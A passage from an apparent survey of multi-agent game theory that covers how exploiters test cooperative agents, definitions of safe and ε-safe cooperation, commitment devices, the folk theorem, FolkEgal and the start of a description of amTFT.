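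When exploitability can't be calculated exactly, researchers train an exploiter. They freeze the policy being tested and use reinforcement learning to increase a new agent's reward as it repeatedly plays against that policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes exact best responses in small, randomly generated Markov games and trains exploiters in video games such as Slime Volleyball. The exploiter can be smaller than its target. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, a language model with 7 billion parameters played a game called Trust-and-Split against a frozen model with about 120 billion. The smaller model did badly at first but began to exploit the larger one after roughly 50 training steps.

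In a zero-sum game, training an exploiter to raise its own reward is equivalent to training it to lower its victim's, but in a social dilemma the two can give different results. Training the exploiter on its own reward gives estimates of the opponent's gain from deviating and the victim's loss to a self-interested best responder. Estimating the victim's shortfall below its security value requires computing that value and training an adversary whose reward is the negative of the victim's. Most tests of cooperative agents only train an exploiter on its own reward.

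The difference also limits how far tools from competitive games carry over. *Minimax Exploiter* (Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues, 2024) penalises the exploiter for moves that lead to positions where the frozen agent's estimate of its own prospects is high. Exploiters trained this way learned faster than ordinary ones in noughts and crosses and in Connect 4. But the method assumes a zero-sum game. In a social dilemma, the same penalty would push the exploiter towards harming its partner even where cooperation would give it a higher reward.

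### What an imperfect exploiter proves

Apart from sampling error, the reward an exploiter achieves is a lower bound on what the best possible opponent could achieve. Timbers and colleagues measured how loose this bound can be in a version of two-player Texas hold'em with a restricted set of bets. They used three very simple policies whose exact exploitability they could calculate by hand. One exploiter learned by combining reinforcement learning with search. The other, local best response, looks only a short way ahead and uses a rule of thumb designed for poker. The figures are NashConv in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per game.

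| Frozen policy | Exact figure | Learned exploiter with search | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always call | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Random moves | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Each of the two exploiters missed about a third of the true exploitability in one case and came within about 1% of it in the case where the other fell short. Local best response did well against the policy that always calls because its rule of thumb assumes that behaviour. Running several different exploiters and keeping the highest result improves the estimate with little extra effort, and the estimate is still a valid lower bound.

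The bound applies to the opponent's gain, but in a general-sum game it doesn't carry over to the victim's loss. An imperfect exploiter can cause a larger or smaller loss than an exact best responder would. If the frozen policy punishes defection so firmly that the best reply is to cooperate, a half-trained exploiter that hasn't discovered this will keep defecting, and the victim will score worse than against a perfect exploiter. The loss is smaller when the victim always takes the side route and the exploiter hasn't yet found the middle, because that exploiter does no harm.

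A failed attack is hard to interpret. Timbers and colleagues also trained exploiters against their own versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing itself. In chess, the exploiter beat a version from early in the program's training but not the later ones. The researchers suspect that the exploiter never won a game against the later versions by chance, and so had nothing to learn from. In Go, their program had beaten two established Go programs in every game, but the exploiter learned to beat it regardless of how long it searched before each move, though the exploiter took longer to find the weakness when the program searched more. The exploiter won by steering the game towards final positions that the program wrongly evaluated as wins for itself.

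*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applied the method to Solly, an agent for three-player Liar's Poker. An exploiter earned about 1 unit per round against a version of Solly trained for 10,000 steps, and about 0.25 against versions trained for longer. Solly had probably become harder to exploit, but the exploiter was a small network with three layers of 64 units, so some of the drop may have occurred because it could no longer find the remaining weaknesses. Bairamian and colleagues describe the same trend in large training runs for competitive games, where exploiters take longer to find a counter-strategy as the main agent improves.

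### Test opponents and cross-play

Simpler tests run a policy against a fixed set of opponents. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the policy, and a good score shows that the policy can cooperate with a partner that behaves the same way. Cross-play pairs the policy with others from separate training runs and records the results in a table. Researchers can also test the policy against opponents it never encountered in training.

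MacQueen and Wright collect several cases where self-play was misleading. DORA, an agent for a version of the board game Diplomacy without negotiation, did well against copies of itself but poorly against human-like players. Two agents trained by the same program can fail when paired even if they differ only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training.

The lowest score in a policy's row of a cross-play table is an upper bound on the policy's worst-case score, because an opponent outside the table might push it lower. Yao and colleagues note more generally that a table of results depends on which opponents are chosen, whereas exploitability does not, and that two different policies can have identical rows.

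Testing a strategy against strong opponents can also understate its exploitability, because they may win much less than an exploiter would. Timbers and colleagues matched a near-equilibrium program against a weak learning agent in Leduc poker, and the program won only 30% of what a best responder would have won. Equilibrium play protects against losses but isn't designed to exploit mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose at random, which only breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock.

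### Tree search against the POLA agents

Tree search can approximate a best response without training a new agent. Before each move, the exploiter simulates many continuations of the game, trying different moves of its own and taking the frozen agent's moves from that agent's actual policy. It then picks the move that led to the highest average reward. The search needs access to the frozen policy and a simulator of the game, which a tester usually has but a real opponent may not.

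*Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) used this method to re-examine agents that had seemed both cooperative and hard to exploit. They were trained with POLA, a method in which each agent takes into account how its partner will learn from its behaviour. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) had tested POLA agents in the game of Coins. When they played each other, they scored close to the maximum for cooperation. Against a rule that always takes the shortest path to any coin, they defected and scored close to 0, the best possible result against that opponent.

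Aghajohari and colleagues trained six POLA agents with the original code and three agents with their own method, Best Response Shaping (BRS), which trains an agent against an approximate best responder. Each pair of players played 32 games of 50 steps. The table shows the tested agent's average reward per step, except in the last column. A player who always cooperates serves as a reference.

| Agent | Against itself | Against always-defect | Tree search's best reply |
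|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.34 | −0.31 | not reported here |
| POLA | 0.23 | −0.03 | defects some of the time and earns more than by cooperating |
| BRS | 0.33 | −0.11 | cooperates fully |

The POLA average of 0.23 combines results from two kinds of agents. Four of the six agents cooperated with copies of themselves, but tree search and other POLA agents exploited all four. The remaining two could not cooperate with copies of themselves. They exploited unconditional cooperators and the other POLA agents, and tree search did not outscore them. Full cooperation was not the exploiter's best reply to any of the six agents.

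The games between POLA and BRS agents suggest why earlier tests missed the weakness. When a POLA agent had just cooperated and its partner defected, the POLA agent cooperated again in 50 of 72 cases. BRS agents did so in only 152 of 950 cases. POLA agents punish a partner who always defects, but they leave many single defections unpunished. Testing them against a partner who always defects therefore doesn't reveal the weakness, but a search that evaluates each defection separately can.

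This evidence is stronger for POLA being exploitable than for BRS being resistant to exploitation. A successful exploiter proves that a weakness exists. The search found no profitable way to defect against BRS, but a different search might, and this one covered only three trained agents in one small game.

The test also measures only one kind of safety. Against an opponent that always defected, BRS agents earned -0.11 per step when they could have earned 0, while POLA agents earned close to 0. BRS gives a self-interested partner good reason to cooperate, but it loses more than POLA to an opponent that doesn't respond to incentives. A high score against a best responder also doesn't guarantee cooperation. When Aghajohari and colleagues trained BRS agents without self-play, the agents did very well against tree search by getting it to cooperate a lot while cooperating little in return, but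 they failed to cooperate with each other.

### Frozen policies and agents that keep learning

Everything so far assumes that the policy being tested stays the same. An agent that keeps learning can learn to stop yielding to a partner that gives nothing back, so its losses may be temporary. Testing such an agent requires a different experiment, which researchers don't always distinguish from tests of a fixed policy.

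Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with a "status-quo loss", an extra training term that makes an agent consider what would happen if both players repeated their last moves for several steps. Two such agents learned to pick up almost only their own coins. To test "exploitability", the researchers trained one agent against a partner that always defects and another against a partner that always cooperates. Both agents learned to defect, and the researchers concluded that the agent can both resist exploitation and exploit others.

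The experiment shows that the learning rule finds a good reply to a fixed partner. It doesn't show how well the cooperative policy that two such agents learn together would do, once frozen, against an exploiter trained against it. The results also don't include how much the agent lost before it learned to defect, and those are the losses that matter if it meets each partner only briefly. MacQueen and Wright study fixed policies partly because a bound on a fixed policy's losses also covers the initial performance of an agent that will continue to learn.

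For some learning rules, there is a mathematical limit on the losses along the way. A no-regret learner is one whose average payoff comes ever closer to that of the best single move in hindsight. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews such rules. One of them, exponential weights, makes a move more likely the better its past payoffs were. If payoffs lie between 0 and *h* and there are *k* moves, its average regret after *n* rounds is at most

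2*h* √(ln *k* / *n*)

The best single move in hindsight always averages at least the security value, so the same expression also limits the learner's average shortfall. In the side-route game's payoff table, the learner has two moves and the payoff range is 9, so the average shortfall is at most about 1.5 points per round after 100 rounds and 0.15 after 10,000, compared with 5 for a player who always yields. The result assumes that the learner sees what each move would have earned and that a choice in one round doesn't affect payoffs in later rounds.

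The learner gives up cooperation to get this protection. Because the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, the learner moves gradually towards the middle and earns 4 against another learner of the same kind. Its shortfall shrinks to zero, but its loss relative to mutual cooperation stays at 3.

An opponent can also exploit the way a player learns. Economists compare what the opponent earns with the Stackelberg value, the most it could earn by committing to a policy and letting the other player best-respond. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) proves that an opponent can earn arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner, and that in constant-sum games it can't earn more in the long run. In some general-sum games, however, it can earn much more. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) notes that this extra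 profit can grow in proportion to the number of rounds if the learner judges each move by its average past payoff. The opponent can first make one move pay well for the learner, then profit while the learner is slow to abandon it. According to Hartline, an opponent can't earn this extra profit against a learner with no swap regret, a stricter condition requiring that the learner could not have done better in the long run by replacing every use of one move with another.

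Some agents can adapt to an opponent while their networks stay fixed. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) trained agents against many different opponents until they could work out within a single episode whom they were facing and settle on the best response. It then froze one such agent and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to steer the first one's adaptation and took the larger share of the reward. A test of an adaptive agent therefore has to let the exploiter play through the whole process of adaptation repeatedly from the beginning, so that it can learn to influence what the agent learns.

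## What makes cooperation unsafe or safe

Cooperating is safer when a player limits how much it can lose to an opponent. In the side-route game, a player who yields in every round to an opponent in the middle finishes each round 5 points below its security value, so it is 500 points short after 100 rounds. A player who yields once, sees the opponent take the middle, and then takes the middle itself in every later round is only 5 points short after either 100 or 1,000 rounds.

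Three definitions make the difference exact:

- A policy is safe if its expected payoff is at least the security value v against every possible opponent.
- A policy is ε-safe if its expected payoff is at least v − ε against every possible opponent.
- Cooperation is unsafe if it comes with no useful bound of this kind.

Roman and colleagues define "safe" and "ε-safe" in this way. The word "useful" matters in the third definition because payoffs in a finite game have a lower limit, so every policy is ε-safe for some ε. The player who always yields is 500-safe over 100 rounds, but this offers no protection because no policy in that game can do worse. The payoff and the security value must also cover the same rounds. Losing at most 5 points over 100 rounds is the same guarantee as losing at most 0.05 points per round on average.

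All three definitions concern averages over chance, so the penalty taker who chooses left or right with equal probability has a safe policy despite missing a quarter of the time.

### Foolproof, robust, unbeatable

Researchers also use "safe" and similar words for other guarantees. In zero-sum games the usage is fairly uniform. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, describe safe play as profiting from an opponent's mistakes while guaranteeing the value of the game in expectation. For large poker games, where programs can only approximate an equilibrium, they replace the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of the player's own approximate strategy and call the result "prime-safe". *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* also relaxes the usual standard, on the grounds that strategies are often exploitable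 because exact computation is too hard.

The words vary more in games where both players can gain:

- "Foolproof" cooperation, in Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2019), *Foolproof Cooperative Learning*, means that no selfish player can raise its own long-run average by departing from the cooperative method. An unconditional cooperator in the Stag Hunt passes this test, although a frightened partner can push it below its security value.
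- An agent is "robust against exploitation" in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* if it stops cooperating once it has evidence that the other agent is uncooperative. The definition sets no limit on what the agent may lose before then.
- *The Price of Paranoia* (2026) uses "robust" for nearly the opposite quality. Its agents should keep cooperating in a repeated Stag Hunt even though the partner's behaviour changes.
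- "Unbeatable", in Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, compares the two players' scores with each other. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, qualifies in every symmetric game with two players and two moves, but a player can avoid being outscored and still score badly.

Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, use robustness in yet another sense. They ask whether a group of learners, each seeing only its own moves and payoffs, still reaches the highest total payoff when one player departs from the common learning rule. In one example, a Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.5, mutual defection gives each 0.2, and a lone defector gets 0.8 while the cooperator gets 0. One player always cooperates, and the other follows a rule designed to maximise the total. The learner comes to defect because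 it sees only that one move gives it 0.8 and the other 0.5. The cooperator then gets 0, which is below its security value of 0.2. Shah and Marden prove that no learning rule restricted to this information can avoid such failures in every game of the class they study.

### Why a fully safe player cannot cooperate first

Roman and colleagues argue that some conflict between safety and cooperation is unavoidable, since an opponent can always meet cooperation with defection. The argument is easy to follow in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual defection pays 1 and cooperating alone pays 0:

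1. Defecting guarantees the security value of 1 per round.
2. Suppose a player cooperates in the first round with probability α. Against a defector it expects (1 − α) × 1 + α × 0 = 1 − α, so it falls short by α.
3. If the opponent goes on defecting, no later round pays more than 1. The player can punish the opponent, but it cannot win back the shortfall.
4. A fully safe player must therefore set α to 0, and the same reasoning applies in every later round for as long as the opponent has only defected.

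When two fully safe players meet, each waits for the other to cooperate first. They defect forever and earn 1 per round instead of 3, unless one of them cooperates by mistake. But a fully safe player can cooperate with some opponents. If the opponent cooperates while the safe player defects, the safe player earns 4, which is 3 more than it needed. It can then safely cooperate in a later round, because its total would stay above the security value even if the opponent defected.

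Cooperation is unsafe only under certain conditions, which some games don't meet. Against a defector, cooperating must give a lower payoff than defecting, as it does in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt but not in Chicken. The players must also be unable to make their moves binding only if both cooperate. If one player's concession takes effect only when the other's does, a defector can't exploit it.

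Safety also depends on the length of the game. If we judge policies by their average payoff over an endless game, a single bad round doesn't change the average, so a player can cooperate first and still be fully safe. In a finite game, or one in which later rewards count for less, a loss in the first round still lowers the player's overall payoff. That loss may be small compared with the gains from a long partnership, so giving up a little safety can make a lot of cooperation possible.

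The demand for protection against every opponent is more controversial. In *One for all, all for one*, the economist Mehmet Ismail (2019) objects that the security value accounts for opponents who would hurt themselves to harm the player. His alternative, the "optimin criterion", starts from a tacit agreement between the players. It values the agreement for each player at the lowest payoff that player could get if the others either kept to it or broke it in ways that profited them.

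In one of Ismail's games, an agreement pays both players 100. Either player can break it to get 105, but the other still gets 100. Either can also make a move that leaves both with 0, so a player who doesn't randomise can guarantee only 0. The optimin criterion excludes that move because the deviator would lose 100 points, so the agreement's value under optimin is 100 for each player.

Ismail's criterion doesn't make cooperation safe in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, because the opponent gains by defecting against a cooperator. The cooperator's worst-case payoff is 0 whether the opponent is malicious or merely selfish. The criterion makes a difference in games where defecting lowers the defector's own payoff.

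### Cooperation that fails from fear

The Stag Hunt is such a game. A player who hunts the stag with probability α can get α less than its security value, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But an opponent who leaves the hunt gets 3 instead of 4, so the agreement to hunt together is worth the full 4 under Ismail's criterion.

A selfish player might still leave the stag hunt because it fears the other player will. If it believes its partner will hunt the stag with probability *q*, hunting the stag is worth 4*q* and hunting hares is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*, so hunting the stag is better when *q* is above one half. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, defecting is better however confident the player is that its partner will cooperate.

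*Safe Equilibrium* proposes a standard between trusting a partner's self-interest and preparing for the worst. Each player assumes that an opponent acts to hurt it with probability ε and otherwise plays a best response. In the Stag Hunt, if both players start out hunting the stag, they keep doing so under this assumption as long as ε is below one half. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, hostile and selfish opponents both defect, so the assumption changes nothing.

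Fear of exploitation can be justified, as Roman and colleagues' experiments with ordinary self-interested learning agents show. They scaled all payoffs to between 0 and 1, so the security value was 25 points over 100 rounds in both games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to defect and scored 25 against both each other and an adversary. In the Stag Hunt, they learned to cooperate and scored 99.5 against each other, but only 0.13 against the adversary. The adversary scored 74.8, giving up about 25 points it could have earned by cooperating in order to harm them. Self-interest therefore protected the agents only in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it led them to defect.

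People can fail to cooperate even when nobody wants to do harm. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2025) discusses "weakest-link" games, where each player wants to match the lowest investment among the others and everyone does best if all invest the maximum. In most experiments, people fail to reach that outcome. A player who expects just one other person to play safe by investing little has reason enough to do the same.

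### Being safe and still getting less

Calling a player exploited can mean that an opponent has pushed it below its security value, v, or that it gets less than a fair share while staying above v. Roman and colleagues concede that their method for ε-safe cooperation protects only against the first. An agent that uses it could still accept less than its fair share, provided that it received more than v.

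Chicken separates the two complaints completely (the row player's payoff comes first):

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Go straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Swerving, the yielding move, guarantees a player at least 1 point per round, the security value, so a player who always swerves is safe. But if the opponent goes straight every time, the player gets 100 points over 100 rounds and the opponent gets 400, when each could have had 300.

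In Chicken, a fully safe player has to swerve every round until the opponent has swerved at least once. If it goes straight with probability α > 0 against an opponent who never swerves, it expects 1 − α, which is below its security value. An opponent who always goes straight can therefore earn 4 points per round against every fully safe player. The restriction is reversed in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a fully safe player cannot be the first to cooperate.

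In *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, a learning program in this position faced an opponent who swerved only after the program had gone straight three times in a row. The program gave in sooner and learned to swerve, so the opponent got the better role. Against an opponent who gave in after two rounds, the program took the better role. With the payoffs in the table, a player loses 3 points by holding out for three rounds and recovers them in the first round the opponent swerves, when it gets 4 points instead of 1. But a player who cannot tell an opponent who gives in after three rounds from one who never does loses another point for every round it holds out.

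Judging whether a player gets less than its fair share also requires a standard of fairness, which the security value doesn't provide. For symmetric games, Jacq and colleagues use the plan that maximizes the lower of the players' average payoffs. Under this plan, both players in Chicken swerve and get 3. In the grid game where one player has to walk around the other, they take turns and average 8, so a player who always walks around gets 1 point less than its fair share each round. When players have different opportunities or costs, the choice of standard is open to dispute.

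### Games that make cooperation safe

The yielding player in the side-route game is vulnerable because it takes a loss on the detour before it knows what the other player will do. Some games shorten or remove this delay, and then even a cautious player can cooperate.

One way to make cooperation safe is to exchange both concessions in the same move. Two people who want to swap goods often use a trusted third party, who collects both items before handing either over. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) looks for exchange protocols that work without one. In its example, three agents take turns as the intermediary between the other two. Under its definition, a protocol is safe if no alliance can wrong another agent without also wronging one of its own members. This protects against rational opponents, but not against an alliance willing to sacrifice a member.

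Gudmundsson and Hougaard instead use smart contracts, blockchain programs that nobody can change once they are running. Each player pays a deposit and commits to a rule that sets its own move according to the other's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the useful rule is to match the other player. A player bound by this rule never cooperates alone, so the contract can never carry out an outcome worse for that player than mutual defection. If both players match, they can cooperate even in a game played only once, and neither gains by switching to a rule that always defects, because the other player would then defect too. The same rule works in the Stag Hunt. An opponent can still block agreement by committing to do the opposite, but if the contracts then return both deposits, neither player has conceded anything.

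Matching also works for investments of different sizes. In a public-good game, where each investment benefits everyone but costs the investor more than it returns to them, Gudmundsson and Hougaard recommend matching the average of the others' investments, rounded down. Suppose two of three players do this and the third never invests. Each of the two then invests at most half of what the other does, which is possible only if both invest 0. If they rounded up, both could keep investing 1 unit while the third invested nothing.

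Even binding commitments don't make cooperation both safe and stable in Chicken. A player following a safe rule has to swerve if the other goes straight, so the other player can commit to going straight and get a payoff of 4. Gudmundsson and Hougaard prove the same kind of failure for a larger game, in which each player has three moves and the safe reply to a grab is always to give way.

Players without such contracts can sometimes divide a concession into small steps. Suppose each of two players can give up 1 point so that the other gains 2. A player who does this all at once, before the other has done anything, risks losing 1 point. If they split each favour into ten equal parts and take turns, each stopping if the other does, the player who starts risks only 0.1. The second player risks nothing, because it always receives 0.2 before giving up 0.1.

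Making concessions in small steps limits the loss but doesn't make partners reliable. The player who gives last has no selfish reason to hand over the final part, and two players who foresee this may never begin. Many concessions also can't be divided. For example, the player on the side route loses its 10-point goal in a single step, when the opponent ends the round.

Cooperation is also protected during a stretch of joint activity that neither player wants to leave. Shedlezki and Agmon (2026), in *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs*, study two agents who travel through a network to different destinations, each trying to arrive as early as possible. At some places, such as a gate that someone has to open, both get through faster if they cross together. Each agent chooses its whole route in advance. Shedlezki and Agmon prove that when the agents cooperate in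 equilibrium, they do so along one unbroken stretch, which ends where parting is best for both.

Cooperation over a longer stretch can fail because each agent may gain by leaving before the other does. In one example, four gates lie along a road. One agent would like to share all four, but the other does best by leaving after the third. If sharing will end at the third gate, the first agent prefers to leave after the second, and the other then prefers to leave after the first, so the only stable plan is to share a single gate. In another example, the fastest shared route passes a place where one agent would leave early, so both keep cooperating by taking a detour around it.

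This stability depends on both agents wanting to arrive early. An agent that takes a longer road to meet its partner, or waits for it at a gate, loses time if the partner doesn't come. An agent risks nothing, whatever its partner does, if the shared route is also its fastest route alone and it never waits longer than it would have taken to get through alone. Both agents benefit from each shared gate at the same moment, so the danger in joint travel comes from detours and long waits.

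### Safe compared with what?

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) define "safe" relative to a different baseline, the outcome of the original game. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off. They call it safe if this is certain, so nobody needs to estimate how the original game would have gone.

Their main example has two countries that both want an oil-rich desert, and each appoints a representative to decide what to do. By default, the representatives may send soldiers to claim the desert, and if both do, there is a war. The countries could instead tell them to send no soldiers and to treat conflicting unarmed claims as if they were as bad as war. The representatives then face a game with the same structure as the original. If they play both games in the same way, whoever would have won the desert still wins it, but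 a harmless dispute replaces any war.

Each country is at least as well off as under the default, but it may still be badly off. A country that would have given up the desert under the default still gives it up. The improvement also does not guarantee a country its security value or protect it against a country that breaks its instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore make each government's instruction conditional on the other government giving the same one. Otherwise, one country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour.

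Conditional instructions and matching contracts both need commitments that the other side can see and nobody can break. When players lack such commitments, choose at the same time and cannot divide their concessions, a cooperator can protect itself in two other ways. It can retaliate, which makes exploitation unprofitable for an opponent who cares about later rounds. It can also set a budget for losses and cooperate only within it, which protects it even from an opponent who doesn't care about the future.

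## Safe cooperation through reciprocity and threats

The best-known rule for retaliation is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. In the side-route game, a tit-for-tat player facing an opponent who always takes the middle gets −1 in the first round for taking the side route, then 4 in every later round for taking the middle. Over 30 rounds, the total is −1 + 29 × 4 = 115 points. Always taking the middle guarantees 120, while always taking the side route against this opponent gives −30.

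An opponent can do more damage than this, though only by lowering its own score. If it alternates between the middle and the side, starting with the middle, the tit-for-tat player is always one round behind and gets −1 and 8 in turn. The player therefore earns 7 points every two rounds, when it could have guaranteed 8. If the opponent also takes the middle in the last round, the player ends up with 101 points. The opponent gets 110, compared with the 124 it would get from constant defection and the 210 from cooperating. Few opponents would play like this, but because the shortfall can grow by half a point per round for as long as the game lasts, tit-for-tat is not ε-safe here for any fixed ε.

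A harsher rule, grim trigger, prevents this. A grim-trigger player cooperates until the other player defects, and after that it always defects, so it can lose the 5 points only once.

| Strategy, 30 rounds | Against itself | Against constant defection | Against its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yield | 210 | −30 | −30 |
| Tit-for-tat | 210 | 115 | 101 |
| Grim trigger | 210 | 115 | 115 |
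| Always take the middle | 120 | 120 | 120 |

A direct opponent plans as though alone on the grid, so retaliation doesn't change its behaviour and protects the player only because the player stops yielding. With a partner who thinks about later rounds, the prospect of retaliation can prevent defection altogether.

### The folk theorem

The main result about deterrence is the folk theorem. In the version that Munoz de Cote and Littman use, the players repeat a game forever and care about their average payoffs. If some pattern of joint play can produce a pair of averages that gives both players more than their security values, the repeated game has an equilibrium with those payoffs.

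To build the equilibrium, the players agree on the pattern and watch each other. If one of them deviates, the other switches to an attack strategy that holds the deviator to its security value. The deviator gains for one round and then gets less than it would have under the agreement.

If later rounds count for less, the players must care about them enough for the threat to work. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calculates how much for grim trigger. Let γ be the chance that another round follows. With the usual letters for the four payoffs, deviating doesn't pay as long as

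γ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

In the side-route game this is (8 − 7) / (8 − 4) = 1/4. A defector gains 1 point, which is small compared with what it stands to lose, so the partner needs little patience.

Tit-for-tat can require more patience than grim trigger. In Garrido-Merchán's example, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, grim trigger sustains cooperation from γ = 1/2, but tit-for-tat only from 2/3. Below 2/3, a partner does better by alternating between defection and cooperation, because tit-for-tat punishes each defection for only one round. In the side-route game, cooperating while being punished yields −1 instead of 7, so alternating is no better than steady cooperation once γ reaches 1/8. A γ of 1/4 is therefore enough for tit-for-tat as well as grim trigger.

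The theorem allows very unequal agreements. In the side-route game, one player could cut through the middle in just under three rounds out of eight while the other yields every time. The first would average almost 7.4 points and the second slightly more than 4, and threats could sustain this arrangement just as they sustain mutual cooperation. Opponents who use threats to get such terms are a separate problem. Garrido-Merchán concludes that reporting that two agents "reached an equilibrium" of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma conveys almost nothing. The outcome also depends on the agents' memory, since an agent that cannot remember the last round cannot retaliate.

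### Computing the plan and the threats

The folk theorem leaves open which equilibrium the players should choose and how to find the strategies for it. Munoz de Cote and Littman's algorithm of 2008, FolkEgal, does both for two-player stochastic games:

1. It solves the game twice as a zero-sum game, once for each player's rewards. Each solution gives that player's security value, a defence strategy that guarantees this value, and an attack strategy that the other player can use to push it down to the same value.
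2. It subtracts the security values from the payoffs, so that each number now measures a player's advantage over playing safe.
3. It computes the joint plan that is best for player 1 and the one that is best for player 2, as if a single controller moved both.
4. It searches between these two for the plan that makes the smaller advantage as large as possible. At each step it picks the weight at which the two current plans have the same weighted total and solves for the best joint plan at that weight. A better plan replaces one of the two. If there is none, the players alternate between the two plans in the proportion that evens out their advantages.
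5. If the smaller advantage is practically zero, the players have nothing to gain from each other and use their defence strategies. Otherwise they follow the plan and keep the attack strategies as threats.

Each search step at least halves the area in which a better solution could lie, which keeps the running time polynomial. In the payoff table of the side-route game, the search starts from (8, −1) and (−1, 8). With equal weights, the best plan yields (7, 7), and no later step improves on it.

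Repetition makes this problem easier for two players. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) notes that Littman and Stone found a polynomial-time method for two-player payoff tables repeated forever, whereas finding an equilibrium of a single round belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe are hard. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013) describes results by Borgs and colleagues suggesting that equilibria are difficult to find with three or more players, even in infinitely repeated games.

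Munoz de Cote and Littman compared FolkEgal with three other methods on five grid games. In the first, both players use their defence strategies. In the second, both use "friend" strategies, in which each player assumes that the other is trying to help. The third computes a correlated equilibrium, in which the players follow a common signal and neither gains by ignoring it. Reaching a goal is worth 100 points. Where the table gives a single number, both players get that amount.

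| Grid game | Defence | Friend | Correlated | FolkEgal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 0 | 45.7 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| Chicken | 43.7 | 42.7 | 88.3 and 43.7 | 83.6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 46.5 | 46.0 | 46.5 | 88.8 |
| Compromise | 0 | −20 | 68.2 and 70.1 | 78.7 |
| Asymmetric | 0 | −200 | 32.1 and 42.1 | 37.2 |

Friend strategies score poorly even though no player in these games is hostile. In Compromise, neither player can reach its goal unless the other steps aside. Two Friend players each expect the other to step aside, so they keep colliding until the round ends. Rounds last 20 steps on average and each attempted move loses 1 point, which gives the score of −20. In the Asymmetric game each move loses 10 points, so the same mistake loses 200.

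The Prisoner's Dilemma row is for the original, higher-paying version of the side-route game. FolkEgal found a plan in which one player takes the middle and waits for the other, and they swap roles in the next round. This is slightly better than the plan Munoz de Cote and Littman expected, in which both players take the sides and keep the middle as a threat. In the Asymmetric game, FolkEgal's plan has player B make an outright sacrifice in about one round in ten, stepping out of the way and losing 10 points so that player A can collect 85. The sacrifice is worthwhile for B only because the threats hold A to its part in the other rounds.

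The table shows what two players get when both follow the same method's output. No test paired FolkEgal with an exploiter, so only the theorem supports the claim that it resists selfish deviation.

### When both players know the last round

Threats stop working at the end of a game with a known length. In round 30 of the side-route game, nobody can retaliate any more, so both players do best by taking the middle. Since round 30 is then settled, a player risks nothing by defecting in round 29, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. Two players who follow it get 120 points each instead of a possible 210. The argument requires a game whose single round has only one equilibrium. It doesn't apply to the Stag Hunt, because hunting the stag together is an equilibrium even in the last round.

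This is a problem for deterrence much more than for safety. A tit-for-tat player whose partner cooperates 29 times and then defects gets 29 × 7 − 1 = 202 points, which is 8 fewer than under full cooperation but 82 more than its security value.

The simplest remedy is to leave the length of the game uncertain, so that the threshold of 1/4 applies in every round. *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (2026) recounts Neyman's 1985 result that limits on how complicated a strategy can be can also support cooperation, even when everyone knows the number of rounds. To defect only in round 30, a player has to keep count, and a strategy with too few internal states can't count that far.

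But simplicity can also undermine threats. If each internal state reduces a player's payoff, a player whose partner always cooperates has a reason to drop the states for punishment, which it never uses. It then becomes an unconditional cooperator, while its payoff from this partner stays the same. The same paper describes a more hopeful result by Cooper (1996). When the reduction per state is small enough, strategies that no rare newcomer can outperform can still produce payoffs close to any level between mutual defection and mutual cooperation.

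### Retaliating within a single game

FolkEgal's threats take effect in the next round of a game that the players can solve exactly. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) presents approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), which is designed to retaliate against an unknown partner during a single long game.

Before the game, the agent learns two policies by playing against a copy of itself. For the cooperative policy, each copy is rewarded with the sum of both players' rewards, and for the selfish policy, each gets only its own. During the game, it starts with the cooperative policy and repeats the following steps:

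1. It compares the partner's move with the one that the cooperative policy prescribes. If they are the same, the partner's debit for this step is zero.
2. If they differ, it simulates many continuations of the game. Half begin with the actual move and half with the prescribed one, and both players cooperate afterwards. The debit is the difference in the partner's average reward:

   D = Q(s, actual move) − Q(s, prescribed move)

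   where Q is the partner's expected future reward from situation s.
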